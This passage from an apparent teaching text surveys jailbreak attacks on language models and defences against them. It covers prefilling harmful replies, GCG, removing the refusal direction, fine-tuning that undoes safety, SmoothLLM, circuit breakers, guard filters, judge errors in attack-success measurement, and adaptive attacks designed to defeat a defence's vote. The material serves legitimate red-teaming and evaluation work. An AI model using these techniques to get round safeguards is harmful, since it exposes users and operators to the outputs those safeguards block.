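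They also give an example of a patch that is both too narrow and too broad. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack they tried, probably because Anthropic had trained it to. It even refused a harmless question in the same format, which asked for the name of the mythical horse with a horn. (Tandon's slides reproduce the question.) Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the 28 attacks tested got Claude to answer.

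### Safety training that covers only the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer a more specific explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

Their first piece of evidence is how uniform refusals are. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. The researchers also found that the right opening is enough to make a model without safety training look safe. When they started the replies of that version of Llama with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Gemma, a similar model from Google, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

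This shows that a few words are enough to make a model refuse, but not that safety training affects only the first few words of a reply. To test that, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the models with and without safety training at each position in a harmful reply. The probabilities differed far more in the first few tokens than later on.

A little probability shows why this matters. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $h$ a harmful reply, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. Then

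$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose both factors are 0.9 before safety training, so the harmful reply has a probability of 0.81. Training that cuts only the first factor, to 0.001, reduces the product to 0.0009, and the model will pass any ordinary test. But if an attacker gets the model past the first token, the probability rises to 0.9.

Qi and colleagues tested this directly by supplying the first few tokens of a harmful reply and letting the safety-trained models continue. The attack's success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. This helps explain why GCG works, since its objective is only to make the model start its reply in a certain way.

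Two things could explain why safety training mainly affects the start of a reply. People who write example replies don't normally start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through the sentence. Reinforcement learning also scores only the replies the model generates, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful middle of a reply, so training has little there to correct.

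The same explanation applies to the fine-tuning failures in the 2024 tutorial. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and six updates to the weights raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. The early tokens changed most. Harmless data also did some damage, as the rate was 23.4% after the researchers fine-tuned the model to summarise conversations. A company can therefore accidentally weaken its chatbot's safety training while teaching it a routine task.

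"Shallow" describes these models' behavior better than their internal activity, because a model can continue a harmful reply even when it has the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined a model's internal activity partway through harmful replies. The reply's own tokens gave little sign of harm, but inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn produced a clear signal, which grew stronger the further the reply had gone.

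### Training against attacks

*Inference-Time Steering for Safety* (2025), slides from ACL's guardrails tutorial, sorts defences by whether they act during training, while the model generates text, or afterwards. This order helps practitioners see which defences they can use. For example, a company that rents a model over the internet can add a filter but usually can't change the weights.

Adversarial training, the main defence in the image-classifier tutorials, takes far more computation on language models. On images, projected gradient descent (PGD) solves the inner half of the min-max objective with a manageable amount of computation. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that GCG uses about 256,000 queries by default to produce a single string, so 1,000 training requests would take about 256 million. After updating the weights, the defender should, in principle, search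 again.

The usual substitute is to train on attacks that somebody has already found. If $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are collected attack prompts and $r_1, \dots, r_m$ are the replies the defender wants, training becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(\theta, a_j, r_j)$$

Without the inner maximum, this is ordinary training on unusual data. A low loss shows only that the model handles the $m$ attacks on the list and perhaps others like them.

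Safety training can still work well on familiar attacks. *WildGuard* (2024) compares two versions of Tulu 2, an open language model, on 2,000 harmful prompts in the style of real users' jailbreaks. The version trained on a collection of such attacks complied with 2.3% of the prompts, compared with 79.8% for the version without that training. The trained version refused 1.2% of 250 harmless prompts written to look like attacks, while the other refused none. But the training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the 2.3% is weak evidence of how well the training works against new kinds of attack.

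The inner maximum is easier to approximate using the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to its reply, because they can change by tiny amounts, just like pixel values. A defender can run PGD on them within a budget and train the model to keep refusing under the worst change found. This restores the old formula and avoids the search over tokens. But the budget is hard to interpret, because nobody can say which prompts produce activations inside it. The model may withstand every small change to its activations and still fail on a prompt that changes them a lot.

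### Recovery examples and circuit breakers

If safety training covers only the opening of a reply, an obvious remedy is to extend it further into the reply. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on *safety recovery examples*, in which a reply starts harmful and then breaks off into a refusal. For the library, an example might read "The murderer is the I can't reveal endings." The sentence is deliberately ungrammatical because it is meant to cover a situation that natural text never contains. The researchers used 256 harmful requests, along with ordinary ones to preserve the model's other abilities.

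| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful reply supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the paper's main set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on the requests from GCG's own paper | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The defence works best against the attack it imitates, while GCG still succeeds almost one time in five. In a standard comparison with an older model's answers, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, which suggests only a small loss of general helpfulness. However, an average over ordinary requests can hide a rise in refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

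*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a training method with a similarly lasting effect. Averaged over three models, the method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe reply 2.7 times as strongly as a standard preference-training method.

Qi and colleagues also tried to protect safety training from later fine-tuning by penalising large changes to the first five tokens of a reply. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. After fine-tuning on the conversation summaries, it was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were nearly as good. On school mathematics problems, the penalty lowered Llama 2's accuracy by about four points. This defence helps a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, but it doesn't stop attackers who download the weights, because they can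 leave the penalty out.

*Circuit breakers* act on the model's internal activity instead of its words. They are based on the idea that attacks vary endlessly, but the harmful replies they aim for have something in common inside the model. According to ACL's slides, the method needs one dataset of harmful replies and another of harmless conversations. Training pushes the activations for the harmful replies somewhere useless, such as a random direction, and keeps those for the harmless conversations where they were. A successfully attacked model then produces gibberish or stops. The slides list circuit breakers under inference, but the method trains a small add-on to the model, so someone who only rents the model can't use it.

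According to the slides, circuit breakers resist unfamiliar attacks better than steering does and do well on over-refusal, although the training and test data may overlap. The slides also cite a later study in which an attack on the model's embeddings succeeded 100% of the time. That attack feeds numbers straight into the network, which a user typing into a chat window can't do. The result refutes the claim that the defence works against any attack, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk to a chatbot whose weights are private.

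*LLM Security* ends with *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason through a written safety policy before it answers. If the library's policy read "never reveal who committed the crime", the model would check each request against that rule. This might help with mismatched generalisation, because a model that can decode a strange request may also be able to apply the rule to the decoded text. The slide explains the method in one line, so a presenter teaching it has to add the evidence, including how much the extra reasoning slows down harmless replies.

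### SmoothLLM and the arithmetic of voting

SmoothLLM needs no training and no access to the weights. Robey and colleagues noticed that strings found by GCG are fragile: changing a tenth of their characters at random often brought the success rate below 1%. The defence exploits this in four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and change a random $q$ percent of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
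3. Have a judge decide whether each reply is harmful.
4. Take a majority vote and return one of the replies on the winning side.

Without the defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, an open chatbot, and 51% of the time on Llama 2. With more than six copies and random character swaps, both rates fell below 1%. Two copies alone cut Vicuna's rate to 13.9%. An attack that Robey and colleagues designed against the defence did no better than ordinary GCG.

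SmoothLLM worked less well against PAIR, whose attacks are in plain English. It cut PAIR's success by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. SmoothLLM also adds typing errors to ordinary users' prompts. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on questions about everyday physics fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and each answer took 20 runs of the model instead of one.

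*LLM Security* explains the method in a single line about taking a majority vote. The audience needs the arithmetic as well, because a vote can also make things worse. Take 11 copies and suppose that each one breaks (gives a harmful reply) with probability $p$, independently of the others. The vote fails when at least six break:

$$\sum_{t=6}^{11} \binom{11}{t}\, p^t (1-p)^{11-t}$$

| Chance that one copy breaks | Chance that most of the 11 break |
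|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 24.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 0.6 | 75.3% |

Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy. If random changes usually stop the attack, the vote stops it even more often. But if the attack survives them 60% of the time, a vote over 11 copies fails about 75% of the time and requires running the model 11 times instead of once.

Correlation between copies weakens the vote further. In the extreme case, all the copies break together or not at all, so 11 copies with $p = 0.2$ fail 20% of the time, the same as one copy. The copies can be correlated even though SmoothLLM changes each one independently, because they all come from the same prompt and some prompts are much sturdier than others.

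Suppose a quarter of the attacks are in plain English and survive the changes with probability 0.8, while the rest are fragile strings that never survive. On average, attacks succeed in 20% of copies. The vote stops every fragile string, but it fails on 98.8% of the plain-English attacks, or 24.7% of all attacks. A presenter who put the average of 0.2 into the formula would predict that 1.2% succeed. The real rate is about 20 times higher, and worse than the 20% for a single copy with no vote.

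### What SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes

Robey and colleagues took the idea from *randomised smoothing*, Cohen and colleagues' method for certifying image classifiers. The two methods come with very different guarantees.

| | Randomised smoothing | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Random change | Noise on every pixel | New characters in some positions |
| Subject of the vote | The label | Whether the reply is harmful |
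| Attacks covered | Every change to the image within a budget | An added string that breaks in a particular way |
| Main assumption | The attacker stays within the budget | The string stops working exactly when $k$ or more of its characters change |

Robey and colleagues call a string with this property *k-unstable*. In their Llama 2 experiments, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. Changing 10% of the prompt means changing 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If the string stops working after five changes, nearly every copy will be safe, and so will the result of the vote. Robey and colleagues use $k$, $N$ and $q$ to calculate the exact probability that the defence succeeds.

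The SmoothLLM calculation is correct, but it depends heavily on the assumption about how fragile an attack is. A defender has to know this before seeing the attack, whereas Cohen and colleagues could certify an image knowing only the attack's size. The experiments support the assumption for GCG's strings on two models. Nothing supports it for attacks in plain English, which a reader or a good language model can usually understand even with a tenth of the letters wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

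*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces SmoothLLM's typing errors with rewrites that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases. In tests on three models and three attacks, this method balanced safety and usefulness better than the alternatives. Rewriting works better for ordinary users because a paraphrased question is still readable, but it gives up the simple count of changed characters that SmoothLLM's formula depends on.

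A certificate closer to the original kind is possible if the attacker can add only a limited number of tokens. Suppose a filter always catches a certain harmful request in its plain form, and the attacker may add at most 20 tokens to the end. The defender runs the filter on the prompt as it arrives, then with one token removed from the end, then with two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the plain request, so the filter must catch it, whatever tokens the attacker added.

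Robey and colleagues object that a method of this type needs more computation as the prompt gets longer. It also needs far more if the added tokens can be anywhere, because there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to remove 20 tokens from a prompt of 100. And the proof doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request in a form that the filter doesn't catch. Certification therefore works only against artificial attackers, who may add a few tokens in a known place. A presenter can show the 21-version argument in two minutes, which is probably all the certification a language-model audience needs.

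### Steering the model as it writes

The usual recipe for steering needs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. Let $\bar a_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{harmless}}$ be the average activations at one layer of the network, measured at the last token of each prompt. The *steering vector* is the difference:

$$v = \bar a_{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_{\text{harmless}}$$

If the averages were $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the vector would be $(2, 0)$, and adding it to the activations would push the model towards treating the current prompt as harmful and refusing it. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

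Adding the vector to every prompt would make the model refuse harmless requests too. Most methods therefore use a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input and turns on steering only when a prompt looks unsafe. SafeSwitch, a 2025 method on ACL's slides, uses one probe to detect unsafe requests and another to predict whether the model will comply. It steers only when both results are positive, because a model that would refuse anyway doesn't need steering.

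According to the slides, many of the good results come from test prompts similar to those that produced the vector. Performance drops on unfamiliar data and on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. In one study, amplifying a single internal feature linked to refusal made the model more resistant to single-turn and multi-turn attacks, but the model also refused more safe prompts, became much less helpful and got more facts wrong. The slides give few figures for these problems, so a presenter who reuses the material should look up the over-refusal rates.

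Research on steering is also useful to attackers. The slides cite a finding that refusal in several models depends largely on one direction in the activations. A defender can strengthen that direction, but someone with the weights can remove it. Steering therefore suits a company that runs its own model and keeps the weights private.

### Filters around the model

The defence that most attendees can install is a filter, which can check the prompt, the reply or both. One of the *LLM Security* slides compares five filters in a bar chart, but it gives no details of the test and labels two different filters "Aegis-Guard-D". The numbers come from a table in *WildGuard*, which shows that one of the two is Aegis-Guard-P, the more permissive version of the same filter.

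The test uses the same prompts as before, with 2,000 harmful ones to measure attack success and 250 harmless ones that look like attacks to measure over-refusal. GPT-4 classifies each reply as complying or refusing.

| Filter | Ordinary Tulu 2: attack success | Ordinary Tulu 2: over-refusal | Attack-trained Tulu 2: attack success | Attack-trained Tulu 2: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
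| Llama-Guard2 | 53.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 12.4% | 16.0% | 0.9% | 16.8% |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 32.7% | 3.6% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 10.1% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Aegis-Guard-D stops most attacks but also blocks about one harmless prompt in six. Llama-Guard2 blocks almost no harmless prompts but lets two thirds of the successful attacks through. Another test in the paper suggests this is because Llama-Guard2, like the models it was protecting, is vulnerable to adversarial prompts. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines missed harmful prompts with false alarms, where higher is better, it scored 85.6 on plain prompts but 46.1 on adversarial ones.

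WildGuard looks best on both measures, though its developers ran the test and trained it on adversarial prompts. The test used only 250 harmless prompts, so the difference between 0.4% and 0.8% is a single wrong refusal.

Over-refusal rates need translating into everyday numbers. Suppose that the bicycle shop's chatbot gets 10,000 messages a day, ten of them harmful. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest will turn away about 40 innocent customers. More than four in five blocked messages are then harmless. At 16%, the shop would turn away about 1,600 customers a day and would soon switch the filter off. (Real customers rarely write messages that look like attacks, so the true figures would probably be lower.)

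Newer safeguards use more specialised classifiers, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers from 2025, which filter prompts and replies. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on a list of permitted and forbidden content. When the list changes, the company can generate new examples and retrain the filters without changing the model. Other classifiers read the model's activations instead of its text. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that a simple linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless replies at the inserted markers, so a check can run in the middle of a reply with little computation.

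A check that uses little compute can also decide when to run one that uses more. If a large filter adds 20% to the compute needed for a reply but runs only on the 5% of conversations that a small classifier flags, it adds 1% on average. However, the large filter never checks attacks that the small classifier misses.

The 2024 slides on causes end with an argument that no filter can be perfect. Imagine a malicious program that contains a copy of the virus detector and runs it on itself. If the detector raises the alarm, the program does nothing, so the alarm is false. If the detector calls the program harmless, the program infects the computer, so the detector has missed a virus. The slides conclude that filtering with language models has the same limit. This rules out a filter that is right about every possible input, but it doesn't show whether the library's filter will miss one attack in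 ten or one in a million.

### One defence in detail or a survey of layers

SmoothLLM is the best choice for the one defence the plan teaches in depth. Attendees can work out the vote by hand, state the guarantee's exact assumptions and think of an attack that violates them, which prepares them for the next block. Recovery examples are a good alternative for people who train models, because they follow directly from a cause of failure the audience has just learned.

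When a session teaches only one defence, the headline number can mislead. The "below 1%" figure holds for GCG against two open models from 2023, but an attendee who remembers only the number will apply it to every attack on every model. The presenter can prevent this by showing the results for PAIR on the same slide. Attendees may also mistake the example for a recommendation. SmoothLLM belongs in the session because it is easy to understand, but few companies would run their model 11 times for every customer.

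A survey of layered defenses misleads in a different way, by making the layers seem independent. *LLM Security* compares safeguards for language models to those on an aircraft engine, which has separate systems for detecting fire, vibration and loss of oil pressure. The comparison suggests that failure rates multiply, so that three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%. This is true only if the layers fail independently. Attackers, unlike engine faults, search for inputs that every layer misses. If all three layers miss the same unusual encoding, an attacker who uses it gets through every time.

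The filter table shows this effect in real data. On the ordinary Tulu 2, adding WildGuard cut attack success from 79.8% to 2.4%, so about 3% of the successful attacks got through. If the filter had let the same share through on the attack-trained model, success would have fallen from 2.3% to about 0.07%. It fell to 0.7%, ten times as high, because the attacks that beat the training were also much harder for the filter to catch. The filter still stopped about two thirds of them.

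## Teaching how to measure attacks and defences

The percentages in the filter table are *attack success rates* (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge (here GPT-4) counts as successes. The same filters would have scored differently with another judge, another list of requests or a second try at each prompt. Presenters of image-classifier tutorials could show such percentages with little explanation because they had a stricter measure.

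### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

That measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ images it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

The other symbols mean the same as in the min-max formula. The bracketed term is 1 when the predicted label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so an image counts only if no permitted change fools the classifier. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run an attack such as PGD and count the images that are still classified correctly. A weak attack misses some changes that would have fooled the classifier, which makes the estimate too high. If a second team gets a lower figure with the same model, images and budget, the lower figure is closer to the truth.

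The formula for a language model looks similar:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{k\le K}\;J(R_{i,k},\,G_i)$$

$G_i$ is the $i$-th harmful request, $R_{i,k}$ is the reply to the $k$-th try, and $K$ is the number of tries per request. $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Robey lists three ways to build a judge: look for a particular string in the reply, ask a general-purpose language model, or use a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text.

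A second team that reports a higher attack success rate (ASR) may have a better attack, but it may also have chosen easier requests, tried more often or used a judge that counts more replies as successful.

The choice of requests alone can ruin a comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 "harmful" requests from a large study by Chu and colleagues. One is for tips on using adult dating apps. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the requests "succeeded" with no attack. Chu and colleagues had highlighted a success rate above 80% for political requests, which OpenAI's policy forbade. Of the ten requests in that category, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly broke the policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

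### One try or many

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working each time, independently of the other tries. The chance that at least one of ten tries works is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{10}\approx 0.65$$

The same attack on the same model therefore has an ASR of 10% or 65%, depending on $K$. A presenter can demonstrate this by asking everyone to generate ten random digits on a phone and count a 7 as a success. In a room of 40, about four people will succeed on the first digit and about 26 within ten digits.

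The 65% also assumes that every request has the same 10% chance, and an average can hide very different requests.

| Where the 10% comes from | ASR with one try | ASR with ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request works 10% of the time | 10% | 65% |
| Half the requests work 20% of the time, the others never | 10% | 45% |
| One request in ten always works, the others never | 10% | 10% |

Nobody can convert a one-try rate into a ten-try rate without the results for each request.

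Published comparisons have used success rates based on different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new attack had 392 replies to choose from for each request, while GCG had one. If a request works 1% of the time, 392 tries will produce at least one success about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports survival after two years for the new drug and after three years for the old one.

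They also tested repetition alone by sending the 160 plain requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each. By their judge's ratings, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the original study, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 attacks scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Some of the 83% must also be requests that were never harmful. Even so, anyone who presents a many-try ASR should also show the ASR for the plain requests with the same number of tries.

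Repetition also matters when every attempt fails. Suppose the bicycle shop's tester tries an attack 100 times without success. If the true success rate were 3%, 100 straight failures would still happen about 5% of the time, so the tester can't confidently rule out that rate. At that rate, a customer who tried the attack in 50 messages would have a 78% chance of getting a voucher.

### When the judge is wrong

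The formula for the effect of judge errors is short enough for a slide. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of true successes that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags. With one try per request, the expected result is

$$\text{reported ASR}=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

If the true success rate is 5%, a judge that catches 90% of true successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will report a rate of $0.9\times0.05+0.05\times0.95=0.0925$, or 9.25%. In 2,000 attempts, it would on average flag 90 of the 100 true successes and 95 of the 1,900 failures, so more than half of the reported successes would be false positives.

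| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Failures | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

More than half of the 185 flags are false, because failed attacks are much more common than successful ones. The success rate this judge reports can't fall below 5%, even for a model that resists every attack. The judge also understates improvement, so a defence that cuts the true rate from 5% to 1% lowers the reported rate only from 9.25% to 5.85%.

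Real judges make errors like these. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that store memories of earlier tasks, compared a judge's verdicts with a person's on 855 cases. The judge had to decide whether stored memories had made a reply unsafe. It flagged 161 cases (18.8%), but the person confirmed only 81 of those and flagged no others (9.5%). The two agreed on 90.65% of cases, but agreement is a poor measure here, since a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the person on 90.5%.

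Judges often overstate attack success rates, but not always. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that take audio input, compared its judge with human ratings of 500 replies and found 43 false alarms and 3 misses. It concluded that its reported success rates were upper bounds. That is reasonable for a judge with so few misses, but not for every judge. The judge in the worked example overstates rates below one third and understates those above it, so it would report a true rate of 80% as 73%.

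Using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet it reports success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge flags 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second. They also cite a real case in which judges often labelled a safe pattern in Claude 2.1's replies as harmful, an error that was rare with other models.

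False alarms also add up over repeated tries. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of replies at random, a model that never gives a harmful reply will have an ASR of 40% with ten tries per request and 92% with 50. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn and colleagues found this effect in practice. They ran several attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. (The percentages printed beside those counts seem to be swapped.) In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

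They then tested four other judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies from this collection. Accuracy was often close to 50%, hence the coin in the title. Every reply in the test had already been flagged by one judge, so the collection contained few of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. Judges are therefore unreliable on doubtful replies, but they would be more accurate across all the replies in an ordinary test. But when true successes are rare, doubtful replies still determine the ASR.

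Adding more judges didn't solve the problem because they tended to fail on the same replies. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. A tutorial can also teach the easier habit of reading 50 flagged replies and 50 unflagged ones before reporting any number.

A judge can also be too similar to the defence it evaluates. The position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a defence blocks every reply that the judge would flag. The measured ASR is then zero whatever the attacker does, even if harmful replies that the judge fails to recognise get through. SmoothLLM contains a judge, so a presenter who demonstrates it should use a different one to score the result.

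### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

A benchmark reduces these problems by fixing some of the choices in advance. The two best-known ones for jailbreaks both date from 2024.

HarmBench fixes the requests and the judge. Schwinn and colleagues describe its test set as 400 harmful requests, sorted by subject and by type. Its judge is a version of Llama 2 13B trained for the task. HarmBench also fixes the length of the replies, because its developers had found that the measured success rate falls as the target model writes more.

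JailbreakBench is smaller. It pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, so that testers can also measure over-refusal. Its standard judge is Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model given written instructions. The benchmark also has a public leaderboard and a collection of the attack prompts behind the published results, so that other people can rescore them.

Neither benchmark settles how hard the attacker should try. Two teams can use the same 400 requests and the same judge while one makes a single attempt per request and the other makes thousands. The benchmarks also can't ensure that an attack is suited to the defence. HarmBench's text requests are mostly single messages, so a good score gives little information about long conversations or agents.

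HarmBench was still in use in 2026, when Schwinn and colleagues based their audit on 100 of its requests because it was well established. But in that audit, its judge was right about only 45% of one model's replies to plain requests and 58% of another's. It is therefore safer to keep the requests and replace or check the judge.

There is less evidence for JailbreakBench. The ICML 2026 slides for *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cite a published result that used it, but their own tests use AdvBench, an older list of requests from 2023. The same slide gives a published ASR of 82.2% for one attack and 88.0% for another. These figures don't show which attack is stronger, because the first comes from AdvBench requests sent to GPT-4 and the second from JailbreakBench requests sent to GPT-4o.

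### Benchmarking and discovery

*LLM Security* separates benchmarking from discovery, and many arguments about test results come from confusing the two. Benchmarking is for measurement, so a benchmark's contents have to stay the same. But a fixed benchmark becomes dated as researchers tune their methods to it and its attacks become familiar. Discovery is for finding new failures. Its tools change constantly, and a result may be reproducible for only a few weeks.

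Showing that a chatbot can fail takes different evidence from comparing how often it fails. If one reader gets a library's chatbot to name the murderer in a mystery novel when it is supposed to keep endings secret, the transcript is enough to show that this can happen, without a percentage. To claim that this year's chatbot leaks fewer endings than last year's, the library needs to run the same test on both. If the testing tool is constantly updated, a tester who runs it in March and again in September can't tell whether a lower score means the chatbot got weaker or the test got harder.

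*LLM Security* recommends two open-source tools for discovery. One is *garak*, a large set of ready-made tests from the chip company Nvidia. It has three main parts: a *probe* runs one kind of attack, a *generator* connects to the model or system under test, and a *detector* checks the replies for bad behaviour. According to the 2025 slides, it came with more than 150 attacks and could run with little or no supervision.

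*PyRIT*, from Microsoft, gives professional red teams components to assemble into attacks. The user chooses a dataset of prompts, a target, converters that translate or rephrase the prompts, and a scoring engine. An orchestrator combines these and runs the conversation. PyRIT suits a team that already has a particular attack in mind, while garak suits one that wants a quick first overview. garak's detector and PyRIT's scoring engine are both judges, so the errors described above affect both tools.

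### garak's relative score

A user who runs garak may learn that a model scored 67% on some test and have no idea whether that is good. garak therefore also compares the score with those of a reference group, which its developers call a "bag" of models. If $\mu$ is the group's mean score and $\sigma$ is its *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely the scores spread, the relative score is

$$Z=\frac{\text{score}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

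If the mean score is 80% and the standard deviation is 6 points, a model that scores 67% has a z-score of $(67-80)/6\approx-2.2$. Higher scores are better, so this model is 2.2 standard deviations worse than average. *LLM Security* calls a z-score of −2.0 "terrible".

The answer depends on which models are in the bag. The rules on the slides allow at most two models per provider, require a range of sizes, and exclude models more than a year old. All the models have downloadable weights except one from OpenAI, so a company that uses a commercial model is mostly comparing it with open ones.

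A good relative score can hide a bad absolute one when every model in the group does badly. Four invented results show the possibilities.

| Model's score | Group mean | Standard deviation | Relative score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 80% | 6 | −2.2 | Poor by either measure |
| 30% | 15% | 5 | +3.0 | Far better than its rivals, but it fails 70% of the time |
| 97% | 99% | 0.5 | −4.0 | Far worse than its rivals, but it rarely fails |
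| 80% | 80% | 6 | 0 | Average |

The second model might win a product comparison, but the bicycle shop shouldn't let it issue vouchers. The third model could be adequate for the library. The relative score helps someone choose between models, but the absolute score matters more for deciding whether to use any of them.

garak's developers measure the bag again every few months, which can change a relative score with no change in the model. If the new group has a mean of 88% and a standard deviation of 4, the fourth model drops from 0 to −2.0 while still scoring 80%. A slide with a relative score should therefore give the date of the bag.

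The usual reading of $Z$ also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is doubtful near the top of the scale. If the mean is 95% and the standard deviation is 5 points, even a perfect model can't get a $Z$ above +1.0. garak reports a statistical test of the assumption, but such tests often miss departures from a bell curve in small groups.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Showing how a defence performs against someone who has studied it requires an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence, rather than a fixed set of attacks. This is the most important lesson to keep from the image-classifier tutorials. Researchers used adaptive attacks to expose the image defences that had only obscured the gradients. SmoothLLM, a defence that takes a vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt, is a good teaching example for language models.

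Suppose a defence takes a majority vote over 11 altered copies of each input, and an attacker's search has found two strings. String A always works in its original form but works in only 10% of altered copies. String B works 70% of the time in its original form and in 60% of altered copies. An attacker who doesn't account for the vote will choose A, which succeeds against it about 0.03% of the time, so the defence looks almost perfect. An attacker who knows about the vote will score each string on altered copies and choose B, which succeeds about 75% of the time.

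Both tests use the same model and defence, and only the attacker's objective differs. The adaptive search needs more computing because it runs the model on several altered copies of every candidate. With 11 copies each, GCG's default of about 256,000 queries becomes about 2.8 million. If a research group can't run that many, its slide should give the amount of computing it did use.

Researchers who publish a defence often test it against an adaptive attack of their own, as Robey and colleagues did for SmoothLLM. If the attack fails, that is useful but weak evidence for the defence, because the people who built it have little reason to spend months trying to break it. Attendees can also compare the adaptive attack's results with the standard attack's. An adaptive attacker can always use the standard attack, so an adaptive attack that does clearly worse was probably run badly.

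In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences with attacks suited to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

Measuring a defence involves more than testing whether it resists attacks. As Rando and colleagues point out, a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless. In his lecture, Robey says a defence should also use computing time efficiently, work with different kinds of model and input, and leave the model able to write normal text. In the plan's 20 minutes on measuring a defence, the presenter can spend 12 on the two strings and eight on over-refusal. The same slide should then show both the success rate of the adaptive attack and the share of harmless requests that the defence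 blocks.

### Whether fixed comparisons still help

Rando and colleagues think the difficulties are more fundamental than careless testing. They argue that the field has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may bring little real progress.

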